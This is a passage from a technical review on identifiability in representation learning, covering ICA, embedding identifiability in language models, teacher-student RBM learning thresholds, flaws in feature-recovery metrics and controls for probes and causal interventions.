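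In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained copy of a model learns the same one, up to simple transformations such as rotations. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the process that produced the data. Recovering the hidden features requires structural identifiability, but the theorems about language models establish only statistical identifiability.

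### Rotations, permutations and flips

Suppose that two hidden features, slant and thickness, are independent standard normal variables, and that images follow the model

x = Wz + noise

where z is the pair of features and W is a matrix that turns features into pixels. Let R be any rotation, and define new features z′ = Rz and a new matrix W′ = WRᵀ. Then W′z′ = WRᵀRz = Wz, so the images are the same. The new features are again independent standard normal variables, because the density of z depends only on the distance from the origin. The two models therefore have the same p(x), and no dataset can favour one of them.

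If R is a rotation by 45 degrees, the new features are (slant + thickness)/√2 and (slant − thickness)/√2. Each has a correlation of only 0.71 with slant. A machine that learned them would fit the data perfectly without having a hidden unit for slant, although a weighted sum of its two units would recover slant exactly. The machine therefore counts as having recovered slant only if φ may combine units.

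RBMs do not have this problem, because rotating binary units does not give binary units. But one can still renumber n hidden units in n! ways and swap "on" and "off" in each, which gives up to n!·2ⁿ equivalent descriptions of the same distribution. That is 48 for 3 units and about 5 × 10²⁷ for 22. Like the relabelled bit earlier, these symmetries do little harm, and the HFM's fixed order of features removes most of them.

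But binary models can have worse ambiguities. In an earlier example, a fair hidden bit controlled three pixels, each of which copied it correctly with probability 0.9. If the image has only two of these pixels, each is black half the time and their covariance is 0.16. Both figures stay the same if the first pixel always copies the bit and the second copies it correctly with probability 0.82. These figures determine the whole distribution of two binary pixels, so we can't tell from the data whether the hidden bit is a separate cause or just the first pixel.

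A third pixel settles the matter. Let π be the probability that the bit is 1, and let dᵢ be the amount by which the bit raises the probability that pixel i is black. The covariance of pixels i and j is cᵢⱼ = π(1−π)dᵢdⱼ, and therefore

c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃ = π(1−π)d₁²

The average product of all three pixels' deviations from their means gives another equation, which determines π except for swapping π and 1−π. With π = 1/2 and covariances of 0.16, the formula gives d₁² = 0.64, so the bit changes the first pixel's probability by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9. Three pixels determine everything except which value of the bit to call 1, as long as all three respond to the bit and share no other cause.

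With many hidden units, a similar condition is that each unit has a few pixels that depend on it alone. Yuqi Gu and David Dunson proved that stacks of discrete hidden layers are identifiable under structural conditions of this kind. The four features that Xie and Marsili planted met the condition because their regions did not overlap. An RBM trained on digits usually does not meet it, since every hidden unit has a weight to every pixel. Its features may still be identifiable, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

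### Independent sources that are not Gaussian

The rotation argument works only because the joint density of independent normal variables is the same in every direction. Suppose instead that slant and thickness each take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the four possible pairs into (√2, 0), (0, √2), (0, −√2) and (−√2, 0). The two new features are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is √2 the other must be 0. Requiring independent features therefore rules out the rotated pair.

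Linear independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact. It first rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, which leaves only a rotation to find. It then looks for the rotation that makes the features as far from Gaussian as possible, because a mixture of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. In the example, the average fourth power is 1 for each original feature, 2 for each rotated one, and 3 for a Gaussian variable. ICA recovers the original features up to their order, sign and scale, provided that the mixing is linear and at most one feature is Gaussian.

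Cocco and colleagues show that ICA finds individual pen strokes in the MNIST digits. Principal component analysis, which uses only the covariances, gives patterns with no simple interpretation. But ICA returns the most independent directions it can find in any dataset, whether or not independent sources produced the data, so finding strokes is not evidence that they are the true sources of the digits.

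### Why unrestricted mixing prevents recovery

The slant and thickness of a pen stroke do not combine linearly in an image. If the function from features to images can be any smooth invertible function, knowing that the features are independent is no longer enough to identify them, even with unlimited data.

In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution by constructing false sources. A construction of this kind works for the grey levels of any two pixels, x₁ and x₂, treated as continuous variables. Let u₁ be the percentile of x₁ among all images, and let u₂ be the percentile of x₂ among images with the same x₁. Then u₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever u₁ is, so u₁ and u₂ are independent, and together they determine both pixels. But u₁ is just x₁ on a different scale, and starting from x₂ instead gives another independent pair.

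Another construction scrambles the true sources. Suppose slant and thickness are independent, with any continuous distributions. We can convert each to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert the results back. The new pair has the same distribution as the original, but each new variable depends on both slant and thickness. A flexible enough model can reverse these steps before it draws the image, so it can fit the data perfectly with scrambled features. Francesco Locatello and colleagues used a similar argument in 2019 to prove that no method can separate independent factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

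These results are consistent with the 2019 claim about hidden features, because Duranthon and colleagues require only that the features be coordinates of the relevant variation in the data. If slant and thickness are such coordinates, so is any invertible function of the two, just as one can locate a town by latitude and longitude or by a national grid. Scrambled features therefore count as recovered. But recovery in this sense means only that the hidden state has kept the information about slant and thickness, and someone looking inside the model may still find nothing simple that corresponds to slant.

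### Assumptions that restore identifiability

One remedy is to observe something else about each image. Suppose right-handed writers' slant and thickness are both standard normal, but left-handed writers' slant has a variance of 4. Among right-handers alone, every rotation of the two features is equally good. Among left-handers, rotating by 45 degrees gives features with a correlation of 0.6. Only the original pair is independent in both groups, so knowing whether each writer was left- or right-handed identifies slant and thickness. Knowing when each digit was written can also work if the variances change from one period to the next.

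This idea also works for nonlinear mixing. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) describes a theorem by Hyvärinen and colleagues about contrastive models, which learn to tell matching pairs of observations from mismatched ones. Such a model recovers the true sources up to a linear transformation and a shift, provided that the mixing is invertible and the model can approximate any function. Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues later proved similar results for a class of energy-based models under milder assumptions. All these results require the extra variable to change the sources in enough different ways. MNIST's digit labels might meet this condition, but Duranthon and colleagues trained their RBMs on the images alone.

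Nelson and colleagues instead restrict the mixing function, assuming that it roughly preserves local distances. A small change in a feature then changes the image by about the same amount wherever it occurs. A white square moving across a black background has this property, because each small step changes the same number of pixels. If the square also changes size, the mixing function no longer preserves distances exactly, but their theorem still holds if the distortion is limited.

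Suppose the true features are independent and non-Gaussian, and an autoencoder reconstructs every image perfectly. Suppose also that its decoder, the part after the middle layer, roughly preserves distances. According to the theorem, the middle layer then approximately matches the true features, up to a rotation, reflection and shift. Applying ICA to the middle layer removes the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the features unknown.

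Nelson and colleagues tested this recipe on four image collections with known factors. They scored each model by how far each learned feature depends on only one true factor, with 1 as a perfect score. On average, ICA raised the score of a plain autoencoder from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE, a model designed to separate factors. The gain was large for simple rendered shapes (0.34 to 0.79) but very small for photographs of a real robot (0.42 to 0.44). The team also used the known factors to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, which nobody could do for MNIST. The method therefore works best where its assumptions are most plausible, but those assumptions are hard to check when the features are unknown.

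### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. The network turns a text x into a vector f(x), the embedding, and has another vector g(y), the unembedding, for each possible token y. The probability that y comes next is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The network is deterministic, so there is no need to average over hidden states, and one can compare f(x) directly with any proposed feature of the text.

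Roeder and colleagues proved that two such models with identical predictions have embeddings that differ only by an invertible linear transformation. For any two tokens A and B, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models. The sums in the denominators cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms gives

(g′(A) − g′(B))·f′(x) = (g(A) − g(B))·f(x)

where the primes mark the second model. If the embeddings have M dimensions, M pairs of tokens give M equations. Stacking the differences between unembeddings as the columns of matrices L′ and L turns these equations into L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) is a fixed matrix times f(x), for every text x.

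The matrices are invertible only if the differences between unembeddings point in M independent directions. This diversity condition requires at least M + 1 tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768-dimensional embeddings, so it needs at least 769 tokens, and it has about 50,000.

A linear transformation can stretch and shear, so single coordinates and the angles between embeddings have no fixed meaning. But if a linear probe can predict a property of the text from one model's embeddings, another linear probe can predict it equally well from the other model's. A study that used only linear probes would therefore gain nothing from training a second model.

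None of this shows that the embeddings match hidden features of the text. The theorem proves only that models with the same predictions share a representation, and it does not cover how people produced the text. If that representation mixed two features in a complicated way, every such model would mix them identically, up to a linear transformation.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) remove the diversity condition and allow the two models to have embeddings of different sizes. They show that only part of an embedding affects the predictions, and that two models predict identically exactly when those parts of their embeddings are linear transformations of each other. The rest can change in any way, even non-linearly, without affecting the predictions.

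They wanted to explain regularities that researchers keep finding in language models. For example, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In the part of the vectors that affects predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of one pair of tokens are the same multiple of the log-odds of the other pair after every possible text. This condition depends only on the predictions, so if it holds in one model, it holds in every model with the same predictions. The differences between vectors for meaningless strings could be parallel for the same reason, so parallel differences do not by themselves point to a hidden feature such as degree of comparison.

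The theory doesn't explain why researchers also see parallel vectors in plots of complete embeddings, where large distortions in the irrelevant part would hide them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours embeddings without such distortions. In the second case, the learned representation depends on how training works as well as on the data.

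### Do trained models meet the assumptions?

The theorems apply only to models with identical predictions, which two separately trained models never have. Even with unlimited training, their predictions would match only if both models had enough capacity to reproduce the true distribution of text exactly. Marconato and colleagues point out that an exact match is impossible if some sequences never occur, because the formula for p(y|x) gives every token a probability above zero.

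In practice, the embeddings agree to some extent. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They found that the last hidden layer, to which the theorem applies, was much more similar up to a linear transformation across models than three earlier layers were. Image models also became more similar in this sense with more data and more hidden units.

Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on the same data, including two copies of the language model Pythia-160M. They found the best transformation of each kind from one model to the other, then measured the average distance between corresponding embeddings as a fraction of the embedding space's diameter.

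| Pair of models | Reordering and flipping coordinates | Rotation and rescaling | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders (images) | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifiers) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

They call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, but it seems modest compared with that of the autoencoders, which fill in missing parts of images. ICA, which aligns the models without comparing them, achieved 25% of the improvement that the best rotation gave for Pythia, and 59% for the autoencoders. Single coordinates of a language model's embedding therefore remain hard to match between copies, even after ICA.

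The theorem might still be useful if nearly identical predictions guaranteed nearly equivalent embeddings. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee this. KL divergence is the natural measure to try because standard training minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model, plus a constant.

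Their counterexample is easiest to picture for a classifier with two-dimensional embeddings. Each label has an unembedding vector that points in its own direction around a circle, and the embedding of each image points towards the correct label. A second model arranges the labels around the circle in a different order. No linear map can turn one order into the other, so the two models' embeddings are not linearly equivalent. But as the unembedding vectors grow longer, both models assign almost all probability to the correct label, and the order affects only the tiny probabilities of the wrong labels. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the models from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly equivalent embeddings, stayed at or below 0.001.

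They found something similar in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with two-dimensional embeddings. In one training run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two models had almost the same loss on test images (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats, so the models were equally good but not nearly identical. Two dimensions are also very few for ten labels. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, so the problem may be less severe in large models.

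*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows that two models' embeddings must be close to linearly equivalent if their logit distance is small enough. This is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' vectors of logits. The logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before a model turns them into probabilities, shifted to average zero over all tokens. The guarantee is weaker when the logits hardly vary in some direction.

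Unlike KL divergence, the logit distance is sensitive to improbable tokens. If one model gives a wrong token a probability of 10⁻⁶ and another gives it 10⁻⁹, the difference adds at most about 0.000007 nats to the KL divergence, but the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. If every token has a probability of at least τ in both models, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even with the smallest multiplier, a KL divergence of one millionth of a nat guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 23. The bound is weaker for real models, which give many tokens far lower probabilities.

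This has practical consequences for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by minimising the KL divergence between their predictions. In experiments with images, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits preserved these concepts better. A good fit to the teacher's probabilities was therefore not enough to recover its representation, even though those probabilities contain far more detail than ordinary labels.

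These results all concern the last layer. For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues proved that representations are nearly identifiable up to rotations, reflections and shifts if the model's outputs are identifiable and the remaining layers roughly preserve distances. They acknowledge that this condition is difficult to test. It is also unclear why the later layers of a classifier should preserve distances, since classification requires ignoring differences between images with the same label.

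### How much data recovery takes

Even identifiable features are out of reach if there is too little data. Cocco and colleagues explain this with principal component analysis, which estimates the directions in which data vary most. Suppose that every direction has a variance of 1, except for one planted direction with a variance of 1 + β. Let γ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. When both numbers are large, the leading principal component is related to the planted direction only if

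β > √γ

Below this threshold, chance produces directions with more apparent variance than the planted one. With four samples per dimension, for example, γ is 0.25, and the apparent variance of pure noise ranges from (1 − √γ)² = 0.25 to (1 + √γ)² = 2.25, although its true variance is 1 in every direction. The planted direction begins to stand out at β = 0.5.

Above the threshold, the squared overlap between the true and estimated directions (the squared cosine of the angle between them) is

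(1 − γ/β²)/(1 + γ/β)

For γ = 0.25 and β = 1, it is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, an angle of about 39 degrees. Ten times as many samples raise it to 0.95. The reduced MNIST images have 144 pixels and 60,000 samples, so γ is 0.0024 and the threshold is only 0.05. Real digits do not have equal variance in all other directions, but a shortage of data seems unlikely to prevent recovery of their most prominent features, though it may prevent recovery of subtle ones.

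Several physicists have looked for similar thresholds in RBMs. They generate data with one RBM, the teacher, and train another, the student, on the data. They know the teacher's weights, so they can check whether the student has recovered them. In these studies, all units take the value +1 or −1, and each hidden unit's weights are a pattern multiplied by b/√N, where N is the number of visible units and b is the strength of the coupling. The physicists sample the student's weights from their posterior distribution given the data. The overlap between a student pattern and a teacher pattern is the average product of their corresponding entries, which is 1 if two binary patterns are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

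*Statistical mechanics of unsupervised feature learning in a restricted Boltzmann machine* (Huang, 2016) studies machines with a single hidden unit. When the student knows the true strength b, it begins to learn once there are more than 1/b⁴ samples per visible unit, the same threshold as for principal component analysis. The thresholds match because the hidden unit gives the visible units an excess variance of about b² in the direction of its pattern, and principal component analysis begins to detect that direction when b² exceeds √γ, where γ is the number of visible units per sample. At b = 1.2, the threshold is 0.48 samples per visible unit, or about 250 samples for 512 visible units.

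Thériault, Tosello and Tantari (2024), in *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting*, extended the result to any fixed number of hidden units. If the teacher's patterns are uncorrelated, the threshold does not depend on how many units either machine has. Above this threshold, the student can learn the patterns one to one, apart from the order of its hidden units, as if each pattern belonged to a separate machine. Principal component analysis could not separate equally strong patterns, because they produce the same variance in every direction of the space they span. The student can presumably separate them because its hidden units are binary, much as ICA can separate non-Gaussian sources.

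The student may have more or fewer hidden units than the teacher. Extra units settle on patterns unrelated to the teacher's, and someone who looked only at the student could mistake these for real features. If the student has too few units, it fails to learn some of the teacher's patterns. Occasionally, two of the student's units learn the same pattern. The theory predicts that this is less probable than one-to-one learning, but in simulations with real-valued weights, training sometimes got stuck near this solution.

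A student that assumes too strong a coupling may fail in a way that is harder to detect. For some amounts of data, two students drawn independently from the same posterior distribution resemble each other but not the teacher. Agreement between training runs on the same data is therefore not evidence that they recovered the hidden features, even when the model has the right form.

When teacher patterns are correlated, the student needs less data to detect them but more to tell them apart. For two teacher patterns with b = 1, a correlation of 0.3 lowers the detection threshold from 1 sample per visible unit to about 0.6, according to the formula of Thériault and colleagues. But at this point the student learns only what the two patterns have in common. Hou, Wong and Huang (2019), in *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning*, identified two further stages for machines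 with two hidden units. With more data, the student's two patterns start to differ, but each still resembles both teacher patterns equally. Each student pattern matches one teacher pattern only after a third threshold, which rises with the correlation.

Hidden features of real data are probably often correlated, so a network may pass through a long stage in which its units respond to blends of features. Thériault and colleagues found the same three stages in larger machines. However, their simulations with three or more hidden units did not fully agree with the theory when the correlation was high. The theory predicted that some overlaps would fall sharply as the correlation rose, but they did not.

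These studies give the student many advantages. The data come from an RBM, the student's design assumes this, and there are far fewer hidden units than visible ones. RBMs trained on real data also go through a series of abrupt transitions early in training. At the first, all the hidden units learn the same direction, and at the second they begin to differ. Thériault and colleagues say it is unclear whether anything like the last stage, in which each unit learns a true feature of its own, can occur when no teacher produced the data.

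## What counts as a faithful recovery

Researchers who say that a model has recovered the hidden features of its data may mean different things. Five standards cover most of these meanings.

| Standard | Requirement | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The model's distribution p(x) matches the data distribution p*(x) | Likelihood of new data |
| Retention | The hidden state keeps the information in φ*(x) | Mutual information |
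| Readability | A simple function of the hidden state gives φ*(x) | R² of a linear probe |
| Matching | Each feature has a unit or direction of its own | Mean correlation coefficient |
| Use | The model relies on the feature to compute its output | Effect of an intervention |

The claim of Duranthon and colleagues amounts to little more than retention if φ can be any function, but to readability if φ has to be simple.

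### Meeting one standard and failing the next

A model can fit its data even when its hidden state retains nothing about individual examples. In an earlier example, every hidden state generated the full range of images with the correct probabilities, so the hidden state contained no information about the image.

A model can also retain a feature that no simple function can read. Suppose half of all digits are slanted and half, independently, have a loop. One hidden unit is on if the digit has a loop, and another is on if the digit has a loop or a slant but not both. The digit is slanted exactly when the two units differ, so together they determine the slant. But neither unit is correlated with slant, so the best linear probe can do no better than predicting the average. Its R², the share of the feature's variance it predicts, is zero.

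A rotation makes features readable but unmatched. In the previous section's example, a machine learned two independent features of equal variance, slant z₁ and thickness z₂, rotated by 45 degrees:

h₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and h₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Linear probes recover both features with an R² of 1. But each unit's correlation with each feature is only about 0.71 in absolute value, so no pairing of units with features does better. Each unit alone accounts for half the variance in slant. The images that most activate h₁ would show digits that are both slanted and thick.

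The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, and in this example that direction matches slant perfectly. If any direction counted, matching would be the same as readability. Matching is stricter than readability only when researchers choose the directions without using the feature. They might use the individual units, or the directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

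Finally, a unit can match a feature even if the model does not use that unit. Suppose two hidden units are always in the same state, but only one affects the pixels. Both track the feature equally well, but switching the idle one would leave the image unchanged. An RBM cannot have such an idle unit, because the same weights connect pixels to hidden units in both directions, so any unit that responds to the image also influences it. In a network that computes in only one direction, a unit can respond to a feature without affecting later layers.

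### Where the order breaks down

Only the three middle standards can be ordered from weakest to strongest. A feature with its own unit is readable, and a readable feature must have been retained.

A model's fit to the data is separate from all of them. An untrained network may retain all the information in its input without modelling anything, and a model that fits poorly can still have the right features. If the three-pixel model from an earlier section assumed that each pixel copies the hidden bit with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9, its distribution would be wrong, but its projection would still rise and fall with the correct projection.

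A network can't use information it has lost, so use requires retention, but it doesn't require matching or readability. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. Researchers found no groups of neurons that corresponded to the two intermediate comparisons, but they found both comparisons after rotating a hidden layer. In the recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences, a vector's direction stores which symbol occurred, and its size stores the symbol's position. The networks use this code, although a linear probe is poorly suited to reading it.

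### What the scores measure

Mutual information is a good measure of retention because it does not depend on how the hidden state encodes a feature. In the example with loops, each unit alone has no information about slant, but the pair has all of it, which is log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the rotated example, if slant and thickness are normally distributed, one unit has 0.35 nats of information about slant and the pair determines it exactly. But the data processing inequality implies that no hidden layer can have more information about φ*(x) than the image does. The raw pixels would therefore get a perfect score, so a high score does not show that a model has learned anything.

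R² has a different weakness. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that it measures whether a feature can be predicted from a representation, not whether the representation isolates it. They simulated three causally related variables and trained a model to extract only one. The model's output predicted that variable with an R² of 0.998, but it also predicted the other two with R² of 0.75 and 0.80 because all three were correlated. When they deliberately mixed the other two into the output, its R² for them fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so by this measure the mixed output appeared to isolate the first variable better than the original did.

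An alternative score, T-MEX, tests whether the output still depends on each true variable when the others are held fixed, then counts mismatches with the intended pattern. The original output averaged 0.12 mismatches and the corrupted one 2.00. T-MEX deals directly with correlated features, but it requires the true values of all of them and a statistical test that works well on the data.

The usual score for matching is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). An algorithm pairs each feature with a different unit so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible, and the MCC is the average over the pairs. The rotated units have an MCC of 0.71. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and a related field, causal representation learning, and found that 25 relied on MCC and nine on R². Both scores remain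 standard in later work, such as *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026).

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on representations they built by hand from known features, so any failure had to come from the score, not from training. MCC failed in several ways.

The MCC depends on how correlated the features are as well as on the representation. Suppose the units are 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. If slant and thickness are independent, the MCC is 0.89. If they have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.99, although the units mix them exactly as before. Joshi and colleagues proved that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation does, though there are exceptions. For the 45-degree rotation, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the MCC from 0.71 to 0.60, because h₂ is the difference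 between two features that have become nearly identical.

MCC can also be high when features are lost. A representation that kept one feature out of ten got a perfect score because the calculation included only matched pairs. When several units share a feature, MCC can be low even though nothing is lost. For example, if one unit holds the sine of an angle and another the cosine, they determine the angle together, but neither matches it alone. Among codes that lost nothing, MCC was about 0.85 with two units per feature and about 0.65 with ten.

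Even random numbers can have a high MCC. They scored 0.83 with half as many units as samples, because with so few samples some unit will correlate with each feature by chance. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when there is more than one unit for every ten samples. This rule may be too simple. Their own formula puts the chance score for m units and n samples at roughly √(2 log m / n), which is only about 0.2 for 4,096 units and 400 samples. The worst inflation therefore seems to require very small samples, not just many units.

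Deciding which features to score is harder. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so the circuit has only two degrees of freedom. A representation of just temperature and current therefore loses no information. Yet none of the scores they tested reliably distinguished such a harmless omission from a real loss when the missing quantity depended on several others. Under the definition of hidden features as a minimal set of coordinates, the circuit has two hidden features, but many different pairs would qualify.

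They recommend using R² when features are correlated, using several scores when there are more units than features, and always comparing the results with the score of random numbers. They did not test stochastic models or discrete features, so it is unclear how far their results apply to RBMs.

### Controls for probes

Suppose a linear probe predicts the thickness of a pen stroke from a hidden layer with an R² of 0.9. Thick strokes cover more pixels, and the number of black pixels is a linear function of the image. A probe on the raw pixels, or on a network with random weights, might do just as well. Researchers therefore need both of those scores too, and only the improvement over them is evidence of what training has added.

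A flexible probe may also have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo's vector for the word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

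| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was barely better at grammar than the linear one but far better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective, whereas dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Measuring selectivity can also change the conclusion of an experiment. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes the identity of each word easier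 to read.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. It found that the same probes were substantially less accurate on the control task when applied to a model with random weights. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and a layer can appear selective because it has discarded the identity of the words.

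High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation genuinely encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests. A linear probe on raw pixels would predict thickness well and random labels badly, so it would be highly selective even though no model was involved. Random labels and untrained networks can't replace each other as controls, because the first checks whether the probe is too powerful and the second checks whether the feature was easy to read before training.

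More recent controls keep a suspected shortcut intact and randomise everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes could distinguish a language model's successful hidden states from its failed ones. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate unchanged. Probes still scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With handwritten digits, one could similarly shuffle slant labels among images of the same digit to check that a probe isn't just identifying 7s and predicting that they slant.

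Researchers can also test a probe on combinations of features that were left out when it was fitted. If most slanted digits in the data are also thick, a probe for slant may be relying on thickness, and it will still pass a test on new images with the same correlation. Researchers can expose this by fitting the probe without any thin slanted digits and then testing it on those.

### Interventions and the freedom of the map

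To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output, because a probe alone can't show this. In the three-pixel model, switching the hidden bit from 0 to 1 raises the expected number of black pixels from 0.3 to 2.7. With a trained RBM, researchers could switch a unit that tracks slant, generate images, and check whether their slant changes while their thickness stays the same.

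In deterministic networks, the usual test comes from causal abstraction. Researchers run an interchange intervention, replacing part of the network's activations with the values they take on another input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these replacements after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

Although a test of this kind measures what the network does, it shares a problem with probes, because its result depends on the map from activations to variables. Sutter and colleagues prove that the test is uninformative if that map is unrestricted, and their experiments show that the conclusions depend heavily on the map in practice too.

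In networks trained to compare pairs of objects, linear maps found the intermediate comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The linear results alone would suggest that the network makes these comparisons early and then merges them, but the non-linear results provide no such evidence about location.

In the name-completion task, the most flexible maps worked even on untrained Pythia models, but the accuracy of simpler maps depended more on training. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Simpler non-linear maps became accurate as its training progressed, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. The simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than the accuracy of any one map. Sutter and colleagues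 also find the linear results more convincing, but admit they cannot formally justify this intuition.

They also tried a stricter test, in which none of the names had appeared in the sentences used to fit the map. The flexible map failed, which showed that its earlier success on new sentences had depended on familiar names. Held-out combinations can reveal this kind of shortcut.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* offers a different response to the theorem. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is contrived, because researchers could still, at least in principle, use the map to control the network. But it holds that a contrived map lacks explanatory value, because a good explanation should predict what the network will do with new kinds of input. For example, if a network compares numbers to decide whether a price falls within a range,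 it should not matter whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The paper cites experiments in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variations like this.

This seems a better reason to prefer simple maps than a general belief that networks encode everything linearly. It also allows for a non-linear map that passes the same tests. But whether a map passes then depends on which new inputs the researchers choose, since one that works for currencies may fail for dates.

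A successful intervention may not locate a feature. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable. Locating the variables requires assigning each one its own separate block of the network and showing that the agreement holds for those blocks.

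### Whether a correlate is a representation

Researchers often say that a hidden unit "represents" slant when they have shown only that it correlates with slant. Philosophers disagree about whether correlation is enough for representation.

On one long-standing view, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that this view would explain why probes are relevant to what a model represents. Retaining information about a feature would then be enough to represent it. But the view seems too permissive, since a rock lying in the sun carries information about the temperature, and few people would say it represents the temperature. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) considers the natural reply that a thermometer has the function of showing the temperature and the rock does not. Having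 a function also makes error possible, which is why a faulty thermometer can be wrong about the temperature and a rock can't.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into three criteria for neural networks. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property. The idle hidden unit described above meets the first criterion, fails the second, and may or may not meet the third. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to one task makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explanation. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers redundant for judging whether a model has beliefs.

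For hidden features, though, the possibility of error matters. Suppose a unit turns on for loops and also for certain smudges. It could be a loop detector that makes mistakes, or a flawless detector of loops-or-smudges. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this difficulty, known in philosophy as Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, and concludes that statistical relations alone do not give a state a definite content. The second description will always correlate better with the unit's activity, because it fits every case. The way the rest of the network uses the unit can be a reason to prefer the first. If later layers use it to tell 8s from 3s, and smudged 3s end up labelled as 8s, it makes sense to call the unit's responses to smudges errors.

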